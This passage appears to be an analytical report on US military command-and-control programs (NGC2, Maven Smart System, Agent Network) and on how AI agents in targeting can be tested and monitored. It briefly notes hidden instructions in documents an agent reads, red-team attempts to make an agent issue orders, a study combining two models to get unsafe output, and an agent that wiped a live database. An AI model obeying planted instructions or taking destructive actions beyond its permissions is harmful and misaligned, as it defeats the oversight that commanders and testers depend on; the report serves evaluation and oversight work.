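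According to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* (2025), the Army tried NGC2 with a battalion in March 2025 and then looked for companies that could expand it to a division. That July it chose a team led by Anduril, a defence technology company, whose partners included Palantir and Microsoft. In September it announced a second award, to Lockheed Martin, for a competing prototype. The Army rated the technical risk of both prototypes as low.

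Anduril and Lockheed competed under different conditions. Anduril's software went to the 4th Infantry Division along with new hardware for all four layers, while Lockheed's went to the 25th Infantry Division, a light formation, to run on C2 Fix equipment. If one division had processed targets twice as fast as the other, that result would not have shown whether the software, the radios or the soldiers made the difference.

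### A yardstick borrowed from companies

The business case that GAO applied to ABMS in 2020 required evidence before a program committed itself. GAO's *Leading Practices* (2025) replaced that one-time test with a business case that managers keep revising. GAO picked eight companies from well-known rankings, interviewed their representatives and analysed documents. These companies start with a rough business case for a new product and reassess it at least every six months. They also hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design for the minimum viable product, the first version with enough function for users to see its value.

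| Older business case | Iterative business case |
|---|---|
| Firm requirements before development | A broad statement of what users need, and a product definition that grows more specific as the company learns |
| Mature technology | An assessment, within the product definition, of how ready the technology is and how much work remains |
| Cost estimate | Preliminary costs, as part of the product's "internal value", which the company expects to change |
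| Affordability analysis | A comparison, also under internal value, with other products the money could pay for |
| No separate element for schedule | Estimated delivery dates for the minimum viable product, with the spare time available |

The newer standard is stricter in some ways. An office could meet the old one with a set of documents at the start, while a company that reviews its case twice a year has repeated chances to stop. Withholding money is also a firmer control than asking for a plan.

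But the evidence behind it is thin. GAO studied companies that were already successful, so its sample cannot show how many others worked the same way and failed.

GAO's slides comparing its two standards list capability and cost as the concerns of the traditional one and schedule as the concern of the new one. The main theme of its findings moved from "knowledge attainment" to "speed to market", which helps explain what the auditors looked for in NGC2.

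### What the auditors praised

The GAO approved of how the Army learned from soldiers. When units took C2 Fix into mud, mountains and dense forest, the Army concluded that it had to strengthen and waterproof the commercial kits. For NGC2, the Army planned monthly exercises called Ivy Sting with the 4th Infantry Division, starting in August 2025, and a larger exercise called Ivy Mass in May 2026. The 25th Infantry Division had its own series, Lightning Surge.

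The Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote detailed reports on several of these events. After an Ivy Sting exercise in early 2026, its evaluators concluded that the Army had validated key capabilities in every layer and had exchanged data with joint and multinational partners. They found the transport layer "resilient and effective", although the exercise had not stressed it to its full capacity. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of resilience, because radio networks mostly fail when they are crowded or jammed. The evaluators left testing with weak or interrupted links to later events.

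The GAO also approved of how the requirements changed. Since May 2024 the Army has twice revised the document that describes what it needs from NGC2, drawing on results from a 2024 test event and other lessons. The list of equipment for each type of unit can also change.

GAO judged NGC2's requirements by a much looser standard than it used in 2020, when it criticised the Air Force's draft description of cloudONE for lacking figures. The NGC2 requirements it cited as examples in 2026 have no figures either. For instance, applications should be "agnostic to computing hardware", and infrastructure should come in a variety of sizes. The Army plans to put details in lower-level documents for each layer and unit, but it was still writing those in 2026. Under the older standard, NGC2 would probably have failed on requirements too.

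Third, GAO praised the Army's use of several vendors. The Army's request for proposals stays open for two years, so it can add a company whose product matures late or replace one that disappoints. Officials told the auditors that having more than one vendor encouraged innovation and let them revisit their choices.

### No schedule by unit and no cost for the whole

The Army's tentative goal was to equip 11 divisions and four corps (the headquarters above divisions) with all four layers by the end of fiscal year 2032. Its schedules stopped at 2027, and it had no list of which units would receive the equipment in each later year. GAO wanted that list partly because the cost depends on the type of unit. Army officials expected equipping an armoured division to cost more than equipping an airborne one.

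For fiscal 2026 the Army requested about $3.3 billion, some $1.2 billion more than for the same budget lines a year earlier.

| Layer | Request for fiscal 2026, $ millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 215 | 6% |
| Data | 140 | 4% |
| Infrastructure | 1,211 | 37% |
| Transport | 1,742 | 53% |
| Total | 3,308 | 100% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the money was for the two layers made up largely of radios, satellite terminals and computers. Much of the public argument about NGC2 concerns the rest, the data and applications. The division also matters for the audit. The Army uses the software acquisition pathway for applications, data and infrastructure, and that pathway generally requires a cost estimate before a program enters its execution phase. An estimate covering those three layers would still leave out transport, which is more than half of the request. Officials said the other programs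 would have their own estimates but that nobody had made one for the whole effort.

They did have a figure for one division, the 4th Infantry, which costs more than $1 billion to equip, including hardware, software and licences. At that price, equipping eleven divisions would cost more than $11 billion, before counting the four corps, repairs or later licence fees. An Army budget review separately identified over $11 billion in planned future funding that could move to NGC2. The similarity between the two totals is a coincidence.

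The timetable also looks tight. In February 2026 officials said the yearly cost would be several billion dollars, including equipping two divisions or corps. If the 4th Infantry Division is the first of the 15 formations and the Army equips two more every year from fiscal 2027, it will have equipped 13 by the end of 2032. A schedule by unit would show whether the Army plans to speed up and when it would need the extra money.

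### DOD's reply

In a letter signed on 1 July 2026 and published with the audit, DOD agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which called for a fielding schedule by unit and a preliminary life-cycle cost estimate. But it argued that the Army had already dealt with much of the criticism. It said that the schedule now runs to fiscal 2032, provided that NGC2 "remains fully resourced", and that the Army's cost office is validating an estimate. DOD asked GAO to update both findings.

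The new schedule names the units that will receive the transport and infrastructure layers. For the complete system, it gives the number of "division equivalents" that the Army will deliver each year, and the Army names specific units only two years ahead. This is a fair compromise, since a list of units for 2032 would change many times. However, the count is less useful for estimating cost because it does not separate armoured divisions from cheaper ones.

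The letter also sets a more ambitious schedule than the goal GAO examined. The Army would equip all 15 formations within DOD's five-year spending plan, which ends a year before 2032. That would require equipping almost three formations a year after the 4th Infantry Division.

DOD's answer on cost is weaker. The letter lists five Ivy Sting exercises, four Lightning Surge exercises and Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's big experiment in the California desert, as evidence of progress on the estimate. Holding exercises does not produce an estimate, though a good estimate should use what they can show about which equipment breaks. Capstone 6 had not begun when the official signed the letter.

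GAO kept its findings in the final version. In September 2026, its web page still listed both recommendations as open. For the second, GAO wants the Army to provide its initial estimate with its fiscal 2028 budget request.

### The security memo

The sharpest criticism of the software itself came from inside the Army, almost a year before the audit. Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, was responsible for authorising Anduril's prototype. In a memo signed on 5 September 2025, he wrote that the platform had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

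Reuters also obtained the memo, and BNN Bloomberg (2025) carried a passage in which Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. These weaknesses make one another worse. If the system does not limit what each account can open, one stolen tablet may expose data from the whole division. If it also keeps no record of activity, security staff may never notice. Flaws in an application could let an intruder in without a stolen account. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetectable access.

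Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that its engineers had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", a narrower claim than Chiulli's warning, which covered the platform as a whole and the outside applications running on it. The Army said it had mitigated the risks. According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an automated digest of the coverage, Army chief information officer Leo Garciga said that the teams had fixed most problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

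These replies are plausible, since Chiulli signed the memo only seven weeks after the Army announced the Anduril agreement, and engineers can repair missing access rules and logs. But the evidence for the repairs comes from the people who built or bought the system. Early in 2026 the Army's evaluators still listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a task for future tests, and GAO's auditors did not discuss the memo.

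Some people objected to the memo being written at all. One critic, who referred to the Army as "we", complained that officials had returned to "our old practices" of documenting grievances instead of discussing them, according to Myers (2025) in *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. A conversation might well have been faster, and Chiulli could have had one too. But a written finding gives a later tester a list to check, which matters more when the software changes every few weeks and its developers judge their own fixes.

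More favourable evidence came on 30 September, when Anduril published an article about a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers used NGC2 to fire 26 howitzer missions, as The Sunday Guardian reported. Even if all 26 succeeded, they would support a claim of about 91 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence, by the arithmetic used earlier for mission threads. Firing them would not test who else could read the orders, so the prototype could have fired every mission on time and still deserved Chiulli's rating.

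### Capstone 6 and the decision to expand

Capstone 6 took place at Fort Irwin in July 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, reported that some 10,000 participants from U.S. and allied forces and industry used 90 technologies against a dedicated opposing force over ten days. Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized".

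The most visible problems were with the hardware. Temperatures reached about 43 degrees Celsius and equipment overheated, according to Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish summary of American press reports. Soldiers laid wet T-shirts over Starlink satellite terminals to cool them. Drones lost contact behind ridges, and some batteries ran down sooner than the manufacturers had promised. Ellis said not everything had worked all the time, but he saw a significant improvement on earlier tests.

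On 29 July the Army announced that it was ready to expand NGC2 across the force. It had already made the main commercial decision in June, when it picked Anduril for the common data layer, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs Potential $1.8 Billion Army Deal* (2026). The contract followed on 30 September, with $162.8 million for the first period and options that could raise it to $1.8 billion over five years.

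The Army's sequence only partly follows GAO's iterative approach. The Army initially committed only 9 per cent of the possible total, so it can stop if the software performs poorly. But it chose the supplier before the division-level desert test of the prototype, whereas the companies GAO studied wait for a validated design before releasing their largest sums. The Army also requested $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 before deciding what NGC2's minimum viable product would contain. That request was less reckless than it sounds, because radios and servers are useful with almost any software.

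The June choice also weakens GAO's praise for the Army's use of several vendors. By the time the audit appeared, Anduril was to lead the data layer that both divisions would share. Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, lists Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks as the data layer's builders, but not Lockheed. Competition continues among applications, for which the Army in October awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million for one year. The Army can swap one of those applications fairly easily, but replacing the data layer would mean reconnecting all of them.

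*III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in September that the corps, based in Texas, was the first to receive NGC2 equipment. The corps began replacing a battlefield network that the Army had fielded since 2004 with NGC2's transport and infrastructure layers. The new equipment includes satellite antennas, a type of hardware that had overheated in the desert two months earlier. GAO had learned that the Army did not expect baseline equipment lists for these two layers until the start of fiscal 2028, a year after the corps began the replacement.

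I Corps, which commands Army forces in the Pacific, is receiving the full system, starting with software. Its units are thousands of miles apart and often have poor connections. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) described the expansion as a chance to test how well information flows under those conditions. The early 2026 exercise did not push the transport layer to its limits, so I Corps may discover some of them after receiving the equipment.

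Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command and control purchases, said in August that later units might have less time to prepare than the two test divisions, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026). The 4th Infantry Division practised with the developers for about a year, so its results may overstate what an ordinary unit can do. The Army has asked Congress for nearly $4 billion for fiscal 2027.

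### Costs without benefits

GAO's standard handles well the uncertainty that made the older standard awkward for software. The auditors accepted a range as the first cost estimate and asked the Army to revise it regularly, without demanding a final price or a fixed list of features. An office that cannot provide even a rough estimate does not know whether it can afford its plan.

The standard is much less useful for finding out whether NGC2 helps soldiers fight. GAO defines internal value as a product's costs and benefits, but its recommendation to the Army covers only the costs. A company that tracked only costs would still soon learn if its product had no benefit, because customers would stop buying it and the revenue forecast would fall. A division cannot refuse the software the Army issues. The Army listens to soldiers' comments, but it learns more from them about whether a screen is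 convenient than about whether the right battery receives the right target in time.

The Senate had asked GAO to review the Army's approach and plans, so GAO had reason to leave combat performance to the testers. That arrangement works only if the test results reach the people who decide on funding. In June 2026, GAO complained that DOD often measures success by money spent instead of capability delivered.

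In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the July announcement that NGC2 was ready to expand, officials said the system had shortened the sequence from detecting a target to striking it and let soldiers deal with more targets in less time. They gave no figures. The fiscal 2028 budget request, in which GAO wants to see the first cost estimate, would be a good place to include them. It could compare how long a division takes to complete a fire mission, and how often it picks the wrong target, with the old systems and with the new set, which costs more than $1 billion.

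## What does AI add to the difficulty, and what can an assurance case settle?

The command systems described so far mainly carry, store and display data for people to interpret. DOD also uses software that picks objects out of images, suggests which of them to strike and proposes a weapon. It changes as often as other software, and its AI adds further problems for testers. The clearest examples are the Maven Smart System, which every U.S. combatant command already uses, and Agent Network, which DOD announced in June 2026.

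### The Maven Smart System

DOD launched Project Maven in 2017 to have AI detect and track objects in surveillance footage, because its aircraft and satellites were collecting far more than people could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Maven's AI makes the first pass and flags objects for analysts to concentrate on.

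Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of this work. It puts many data feeds on one map, tracks targets and recommends available weapons. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, turned a point on the map into a detection with a few clicks, moved it into a workflow, compared courses of action and chose one. In the air base example, a battle manager using Maven could do in one program what now takes three screens and some retyping. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the software has cut the time from sensor to weapon from hours to minutes or less, but gives no test conditions or error rate.

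Maven spread quickly. Its first contract, signed in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later DOD raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Stanley said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Staff now also use it for supply, readiness and budget data (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October.

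NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System, which it declared fully capable in technical terms on 22 June (NATO, 2026). Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reported that the system had met all the requirements of the alliance's operations command and received security accreditation for classified networks. NATO judged its own purchase, and the announcement contains no measurements that an outsider could use.

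Maven's formal status has lagged behind its use. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, which gives it a stable place in DOD's budget, by the end of September. His memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including one to move the system's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to CDAO. It also let the research and engineering office change the timetable if any task would delay delivery to the forces. It is unclear whether DOD met the deadline. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that DOD leaders have considered combining Maven with another CDAO product, Edge Data Mesh, in a single command and control program. Testers would then have to evaluate a different system from the one commanders use today.

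Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing because people like it. That is good evidence that staff find it convenient, and it probably saves them time. But popularity is poor evidence of accuracy, because a false detection looks just as convenient on the screen as a true one. Training also lagged behind use. The U.S. Army quoted its training lead for Maven as saying that the system was "being fielded so fast" that soldiers needed instruction as quickly as possible.

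### Agent Network

An AI agent is software in which a model pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing which sources to search and which tools to use. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release of 25 June 2026, the department promised agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". CDAO leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Europe, and Latin America. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building on earlier work, including Maven.

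DOD promised that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but this still leaves the agents a lot of influence. CDAO describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The first uses include predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. An agent that chooses which databases to search and which three options to show has already ruled out most of the possible targets before the commander chooses.

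Opinions differ on how well agents can do this work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cited Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argued in July 2025 that language models perform a limited number of operations for each word fragment they produce. He reasoned that a model must sometimes make up an answer when a task needs more computation than that. The argument is much weaker for an agent that passes the hard calculation to an ordinary program, because it concerns only what a model can compute unaided. It also does not include an error rate for the many easy tasks in a headquarters.

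Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told the same outlet he had seen these systems cut weeks of analysts' work to an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database. A DOD intelligence security official outside the program said keeping track of every agent's performance was a major challenge. The official works among people building agents across DOD and was enthusiastic about the agents, which makes the admission more credible.

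### What is missing from the public record

DOD promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, but the release contains no test plan, performance thresholds or results. Feinberg made a similar promise about Maven in March. No independent test report on either system is publicly known, nor is any audit devoted to Maven.

Classified tests may well exist. Pentagon spokespersons declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about Maven, citing operational security, and DOD has sound reasons to hide which kinds of vehicle a detector misses. But it could publish the number of trials, the commands that took part and the name of the office that judged the results, and this would not help an enemy much. DOT&E gave comparable details about the air defense network IBCS in 2016, along with its failure rates.

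Outsiders don't currently know how often Maven's flags are wrong, whether the error rate differs between regions, how often operators notice a mistake, or which models run in either system. The published numbers cover contracts, users and speed.

### Accuracy in one theatre may not carry over to another

Combatant commands face different terrain, weather and enemies, and an AI model's training examples may resemble one region more than another. A detector trained mostly on launchers in open desert may miss them under trees.

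A change in the mix of objects can be as harmful, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. It examines 10,000 vehicles in each of two theatres.

| | Theatre with many launchers | Theatre with few launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 1,000 | 10 |
| Launchers flagged | 900 | 9 |
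| Other vehicles flagged | 90 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 8% |

An officer who learned to trust the flags in the first theatre and kept trusting them in the second would be wrong about 11 times out of 12. Commanders would therefore learn little from a single accuracy figure for Maven. If testers published the two underlying rates, each command could combine them with its own estimate of how common launchers are, though somebody would still have to check that the rates held locally.

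### Updates change behaviour, and so does ordinary use

With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects, but replacing an AI model can change the system's answer to any input. Suppose the old model is right on 950 of 1,000 stored cases and the new one on 960. The new model is better on average, but it may have fixed 40 of the old errors and introduced 30 new ones. Three-quarters of its 40 errors would then be on cases the old model got right, where operators had learned to trust the system.

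Running the file of test cases once is not enough, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A model that gets a case right 80 per cent of the time will usually pass a single check, but ten runs would produce at least one wrong answer 89 per cent of the time. Computers can run and check these repeats cheaply, provided that testers know the correct answer to every case.

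An agent's behaviour can also change without any update. An agent may keep notes from earlier sessions and use them later, so its behaviour depends on what it has done since the test. A rule that requires new tests only after a new release would not cover that change either.

### Operators can trust the software too much or too little

DOD relies on people to catch AI errors, so testers need to evaluate the operator and machine together. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a conference session in Seoul, compares a system that is 95 per cent reliable with one that is 90 per cent reliable. The second may perform better in practice if users can easily correct its mistakes but struggle to correct the first system's.

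Suppose one algorithm is right 95 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. The first algorithm's crew catches one in five of its errors, the second's catches four in five, and both crews overrule 2 per cent of correct recommendations. The first team is then right 94.1 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.2) and the second 96.2 per cent (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.8), so a buyer who compared only the algorithms would choose the worse team.

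Testers rarely have these figures. David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, told the session that many programs assume a person will step in to fix machine errors, but that testers generally do not check this effectively. They also often ignore cases where a person overrides a correct choice. One reason is the number of people needed, since AI testing usually relies on huge numbers of cases and a military test might get a few dozen participants.

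The shortage is worse for systems that rarely make errors. If the software errs in 2 per cent of cases, testers need about 1,500 crewed trials to see how operators handle 30 natural errors. Testers can plant errors to save time, but crews who expect planted errors will check the output more carefully than crews on a quiet night shift.

Approval records from real operations are no substitute for testing. Operators approve more recommendations when the software improves, but also when they stop reading carefully, so a 99 per cent approval rate could mean either. Testers would learn more from the rejections and the reasons for them. Officials thought AI could make 5,000 targets a day possible, and under that time pressure, careful reading would be the easiest thing to cut.

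### How errors add up over ten steps

Maven users choose many of the steps themselves, but an agent may run a whole sequence before anyone sees the result. It might search for new reports, select the relevant ones, extract positions, match them with tracks, check friendly units, and continue through further steps to a recommendation. If an agent takes ten independent steps and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, all ten succeed with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. Nearly one recommendation in five would then involve at least one mistake.

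To raise the reliability of the whole sequence to 95 per cent, the developers would need about 99.5 per cent reliability at every step. To claim 99.5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, testers need 460 trials of each step without a failure, compared with 114 to claim 98 per cent.

The independence assumption is unrealistic because each step works on the output of the one before. If each of the ten steps fails in 2 per cent of runs, the whole chain can succeed anywhere between 80 per cent of the time, when the failures all fall in different runs, and 98 per cent, when they all fall in the same ones. A later step may also repair an earlier mistake. The result can be worse than 80 per cent if engineers measured the 98 per cent by feeding each step clean data, since a step that works on a tidy report may fail on another agent's slightly garbled summary. The 82 per cent figure is a useful warning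 about long chains, but a real estimate requires testing the whole chain.

### The eight assumptions behind conventional tests

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough public attempt to work out how AI agents affect military testing, in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They wrote it for an AI governance program run by Arcadia Impact. They screened 26 documents, mostly from U.S., British and NATO military bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices, counting a practice only if the source described what testers examine, at which stage, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

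The paper examines what each practice assumes about the system under test. It identifies eight assumptions and argues that agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two transfers of a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack without protection |
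| Specifiable inputs | They can list the inputs in advance | The agent picks its own sources, and a document it finds may contain hidden instructions |
| Fixed integration | Connected tools and systems stay as tested | An ally's system joins after certification |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Small early differences grow, and two staffs get different plans from the same facts |
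| Current evidence | Results hold until somebody declares a change | The agent passes its own guesses to the next watch along with real observations |
| Stable objectives | The goal does not move during the test or afterwards | The agent reorders priorities, perhaps because it has misread the commander's intent |
| Composability | Tested parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Supply and strike plans are each sound but assume different unit positions |
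| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can read them |

Some of these assumptions are already doubtful for ordinary command software. The data-link programs examined earlier had open boundaries and parts that worked only in isolation. Agents make the fifth and sixth assumptions much more doubtful. Unlike a conventional system, an agent can build up opinions between watches and decide that a different task has become more urgent. An outside observer also can't tell from the change of priorities alone whether the agent has responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood its orders.

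Richard and colleagues acknowledge substantial limits to their study. They used public documents, so classified programs may have solved problems that look unsolved. Formal frameworks seldom record the improvised methods of experienced testers. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. Most importantly, the team inferred the damage to the eight assumptions from how agents and test methods work, without testing an agent in a military headquarters.

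The study also leaves out rule-based software, older kinds of machine learning, and chatbots that answer a single question without keeping context. Its scope clearly includes Agent Network but probably excludes much of Maven's image recognition, so its conclusions do not apply to every AI function in a command post. Testers can still evaluate an image detector by collecting a large set of labelled pictures from the right theatre and counting the errors.

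### Building an assurance case

Richard and colleagues propose a remedy based on the assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to explicit claims about a system in its intended use. The claims are what must hold for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument is the reasoning for why test results should hold in the field. Because an agent can drift from the system that testers examined, they add conditions under which the evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

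An assurance case for the air base might cover an agent that reads the track, the intelligence and the state of the interceptors, and recommends a weapon to the battle manager. All the figures here are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At this base, with up to 20 incoming missiles and a stated level of jamming, at least 95% of the agent's recommendations are correct and arrive within 100 seconds. The agent cannot send an order. |
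| Evidence | 45 varied trials with crews and no wrong or late recommendation; 10,000 replayed cases; an attempt by a separate team to make the agent send an order; results of crews facing planted errors |
| Argument | The trials used the base's own radar, crews and data links. The missile speeds and jamming matched current intelligence. A panel that had not built the agent decided which recommendations were correct. |
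| Expiry | Six months pass, or the model, tools or connected systems change, or the enemy fields a new missile, or monthly checks find too many errors |

Stated this way, the claim is open to challenge. It is based on 45 trials of a 20-missile raid and doesn't cover a raid by 200 drones. If a drone raid occurs, the crew should go back to choosing weapons without the agent. The table's claims depend on different kinds of evidence. The claim that the agent cannot send an order depends on access rules in the software, which engineers can check almost completely. The 95 per cent figure depends on statistics. The claim that crews can catch errors depends on a small human trial, which is the weakest evidence in the case.

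The argument deserves the most attention because it is the part a program office is most likely to skip. For example, if the trial crews had spent a month with the developers, the evidence would be real, but the claim might still be false for an ordinary crew.

Choosing the expiry threshold is also difficult. Suppose officers check 100 recommendations every month after the event, and the evidence expires if they find ten or more errors. If the true success rate is still 95 per cent, the rule raises a false alarm in about 3 per cent of months. If the rate has fallen to 85 per cent, the rule detects the decline in 94 per cent of months. But if it has fallen to 90 per cent, so that errors have doubled, the rule has only a 55 per cent chance of detecting the decline in any one month. A stricter threshold would detect more declines but stop a healthy system more often. Richard and colleagues regard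 setting the threshold as a primary unsolved problem, because nobody yet knows how much change in an agent's behaviour should trigger new tests or withdrawal.

### Ten claims and the methods behind them

Richard and colleagues derived ten narrower claims that an assurance case for an AI agent might need, and looked for methods that could support each. They did not grade the claims, so the last column below is this report's rough sorting, based on the limits they describe. "Usable" means usable for a narrow task, since hardly any of these methods has been tested in a military headquarters.

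| Claim | Most promising method | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has a defined role and operating conditions | Written operating limits, with scenarios sampled from within them | Usable |
| 2. Testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps behind a good-looking answer | Rules and automatic checks applied to each step | Partly usable |
| 3. Software checks serious actions against rules before they take effect | A blocking check between the model and its tools | Usable for precise rules |
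| 4. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation | Repeated runs that establish the normal spread | Usable before fielding |
| 5. They can find the cause of a change | Detailed logs, replay and controlled changes to the agent's memory | Partly usable |
| 6. Corrections reach everything that relied on the wrong information | Tracing which conclusions came from which record | Not ready |
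| 7. Confidence in the parts carries over to the assembled system | New tests of the whole assembly | Partly usable |
| 8. Testers can observe and test what agents send one another | Distorted messages and structured handovers | Partly usable |
| 9. They can trace a failure and see how it spreads | Deliberate faults inserted at each handover | Partly usable |
| 10. They can detect unplanned abilities or goals | Continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour | Not ready |

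The first claim relies on a method used for driverless cars. Developers state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then sample test scenarios from that range. A headquarters can do the same for a modest job, such as recommending weapons at one base. The method is much weaker for a campaign, because it is harder to list everything an intelligent enemy might try than to list types of road.

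The third claim has the firmest support. A checker between the model and its tools can refuse any order against a track marked friendly, however persuasive the agent's reasoning is. Engineers can test that rule exhaustively or even prove it mathematically. The method doesn't work for goals such as "protect the base", which no program can check directly. It also depends on accurate data, since the checker will allow an order against a friendly aircraft wrongly marked hostile.

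Judging whole sequences of steps, the second claim, is only partly solved. Testers can write exact rules for some requirements, such as that the agent consult flight plans before it calls a track hostile. For open-ended reasoning they often need another AI model to act as judge, and those judges are unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite a comparison in which no judge performed well on every type of task. In other work, rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. In a third study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions increased the judges' false positives by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence the agent's text might do the same. AI judges can help testers sort through thousands of runs, but they shouldn't certify anything yet.

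Testing the fourth claim before fielding mostly takes time. Testers run the same task many times with the same model, settings and starting memory, and record the spread of results. In service, monitors can compare live behaviour with that baseline and warn of unusual tool use or a sudden change in goals. But if a monitor keeps adjusting its baseline to recent behaviour, it may miss a slow decline because the baseline declines too. Pooling old trials with new ones carries the same risk.

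Finding out why an AI agent's behaviour changed is harder than noticing the change. Logs show which records and tools the agent used, and engineers can repeat a failure by replaying the recorded inputs, but neither method proves which record caused it. To establish that, engineers have to change one item in the agent's memory and keep everything else the same. This works only if the system labelled each item with its source when storing it, which few systems appear to do.

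Correction, the sixth claim, matters a great deal in battle management. If an analyst discovers that track 417 is a friendly aircraft, the correction must reach the map, every summary that mentioned the track and every plan built on those summaries before someone fires. Researchers have proposed ways to trace these links, but current systems often lose them as information spreads between agents and sessions. One practical check would be to keep a frozen copy of the agent as testers certified it, periodically feed it and the agent in use the same live data, and see how far their answers diverge.

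The last four claims concern groups of agents, which can be unsafe even when each agent is safe on its own. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), which Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone and 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The experiment tested deliberate attacks and involved no military system, so the figure doesn't predict how often Agent Network would fail. It does show that testers have to attack the assembled system. They also have to run it many times. In a survey of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven reported gains smaller than the normal variation between runs.

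Inserting faults, an old engineering technique, works fairly well for testing the ninth claim. A tester can change one position in the message from the intelligence agent to the weapons agent and see whether anyone notices. Researchers have also sorted known failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, which testers can work through. Checks at each handover tend to catch a malformed position but miss one that is wrong but plausible.

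Supplier diversity also affects these claims. If most agents depend on one or two underlying models, they can all make the same mistake at once, and no test of a single system will reveal that risk. Maven raises a similar concern because one contractor's platform is in every U.S. combatant command and NATO has another version of it.

### The missing claim about human control

None of the ten claims covers the eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the agent. Richard and colleagues left it out because testing it requires experiments with people, which their collection of practices did not include, and because testers can't tell whether an operator trusts an agent the right amount until they know how reliable the agent is.

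This gap matters more than any other in the list, since DOD's main public assurance about Agent Network is that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Testers could check this by giving ordinary officers realistic workloads, planting errors at an unpredictable rate, and recording how many errors they caught, how long they took and how many correct recommendations they rejected. The work by Helmer and colleagues suggests why such results are scarce, but even 30 officers facing ten planted errors each would produce 300 observations, enough to tell a crew that catches most errors from one that approves nearly everything.

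Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that staff check the work of its AI agents every day, retrain them where necessary and decide task by task what the agents may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, a person remains involved in all of the agents' work. Eubank did not give the error rates at which an agent gains or loses independence. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether agents get more independence because they have proved reliable or because staff have grown used to them.

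### When the case becomes paperwork

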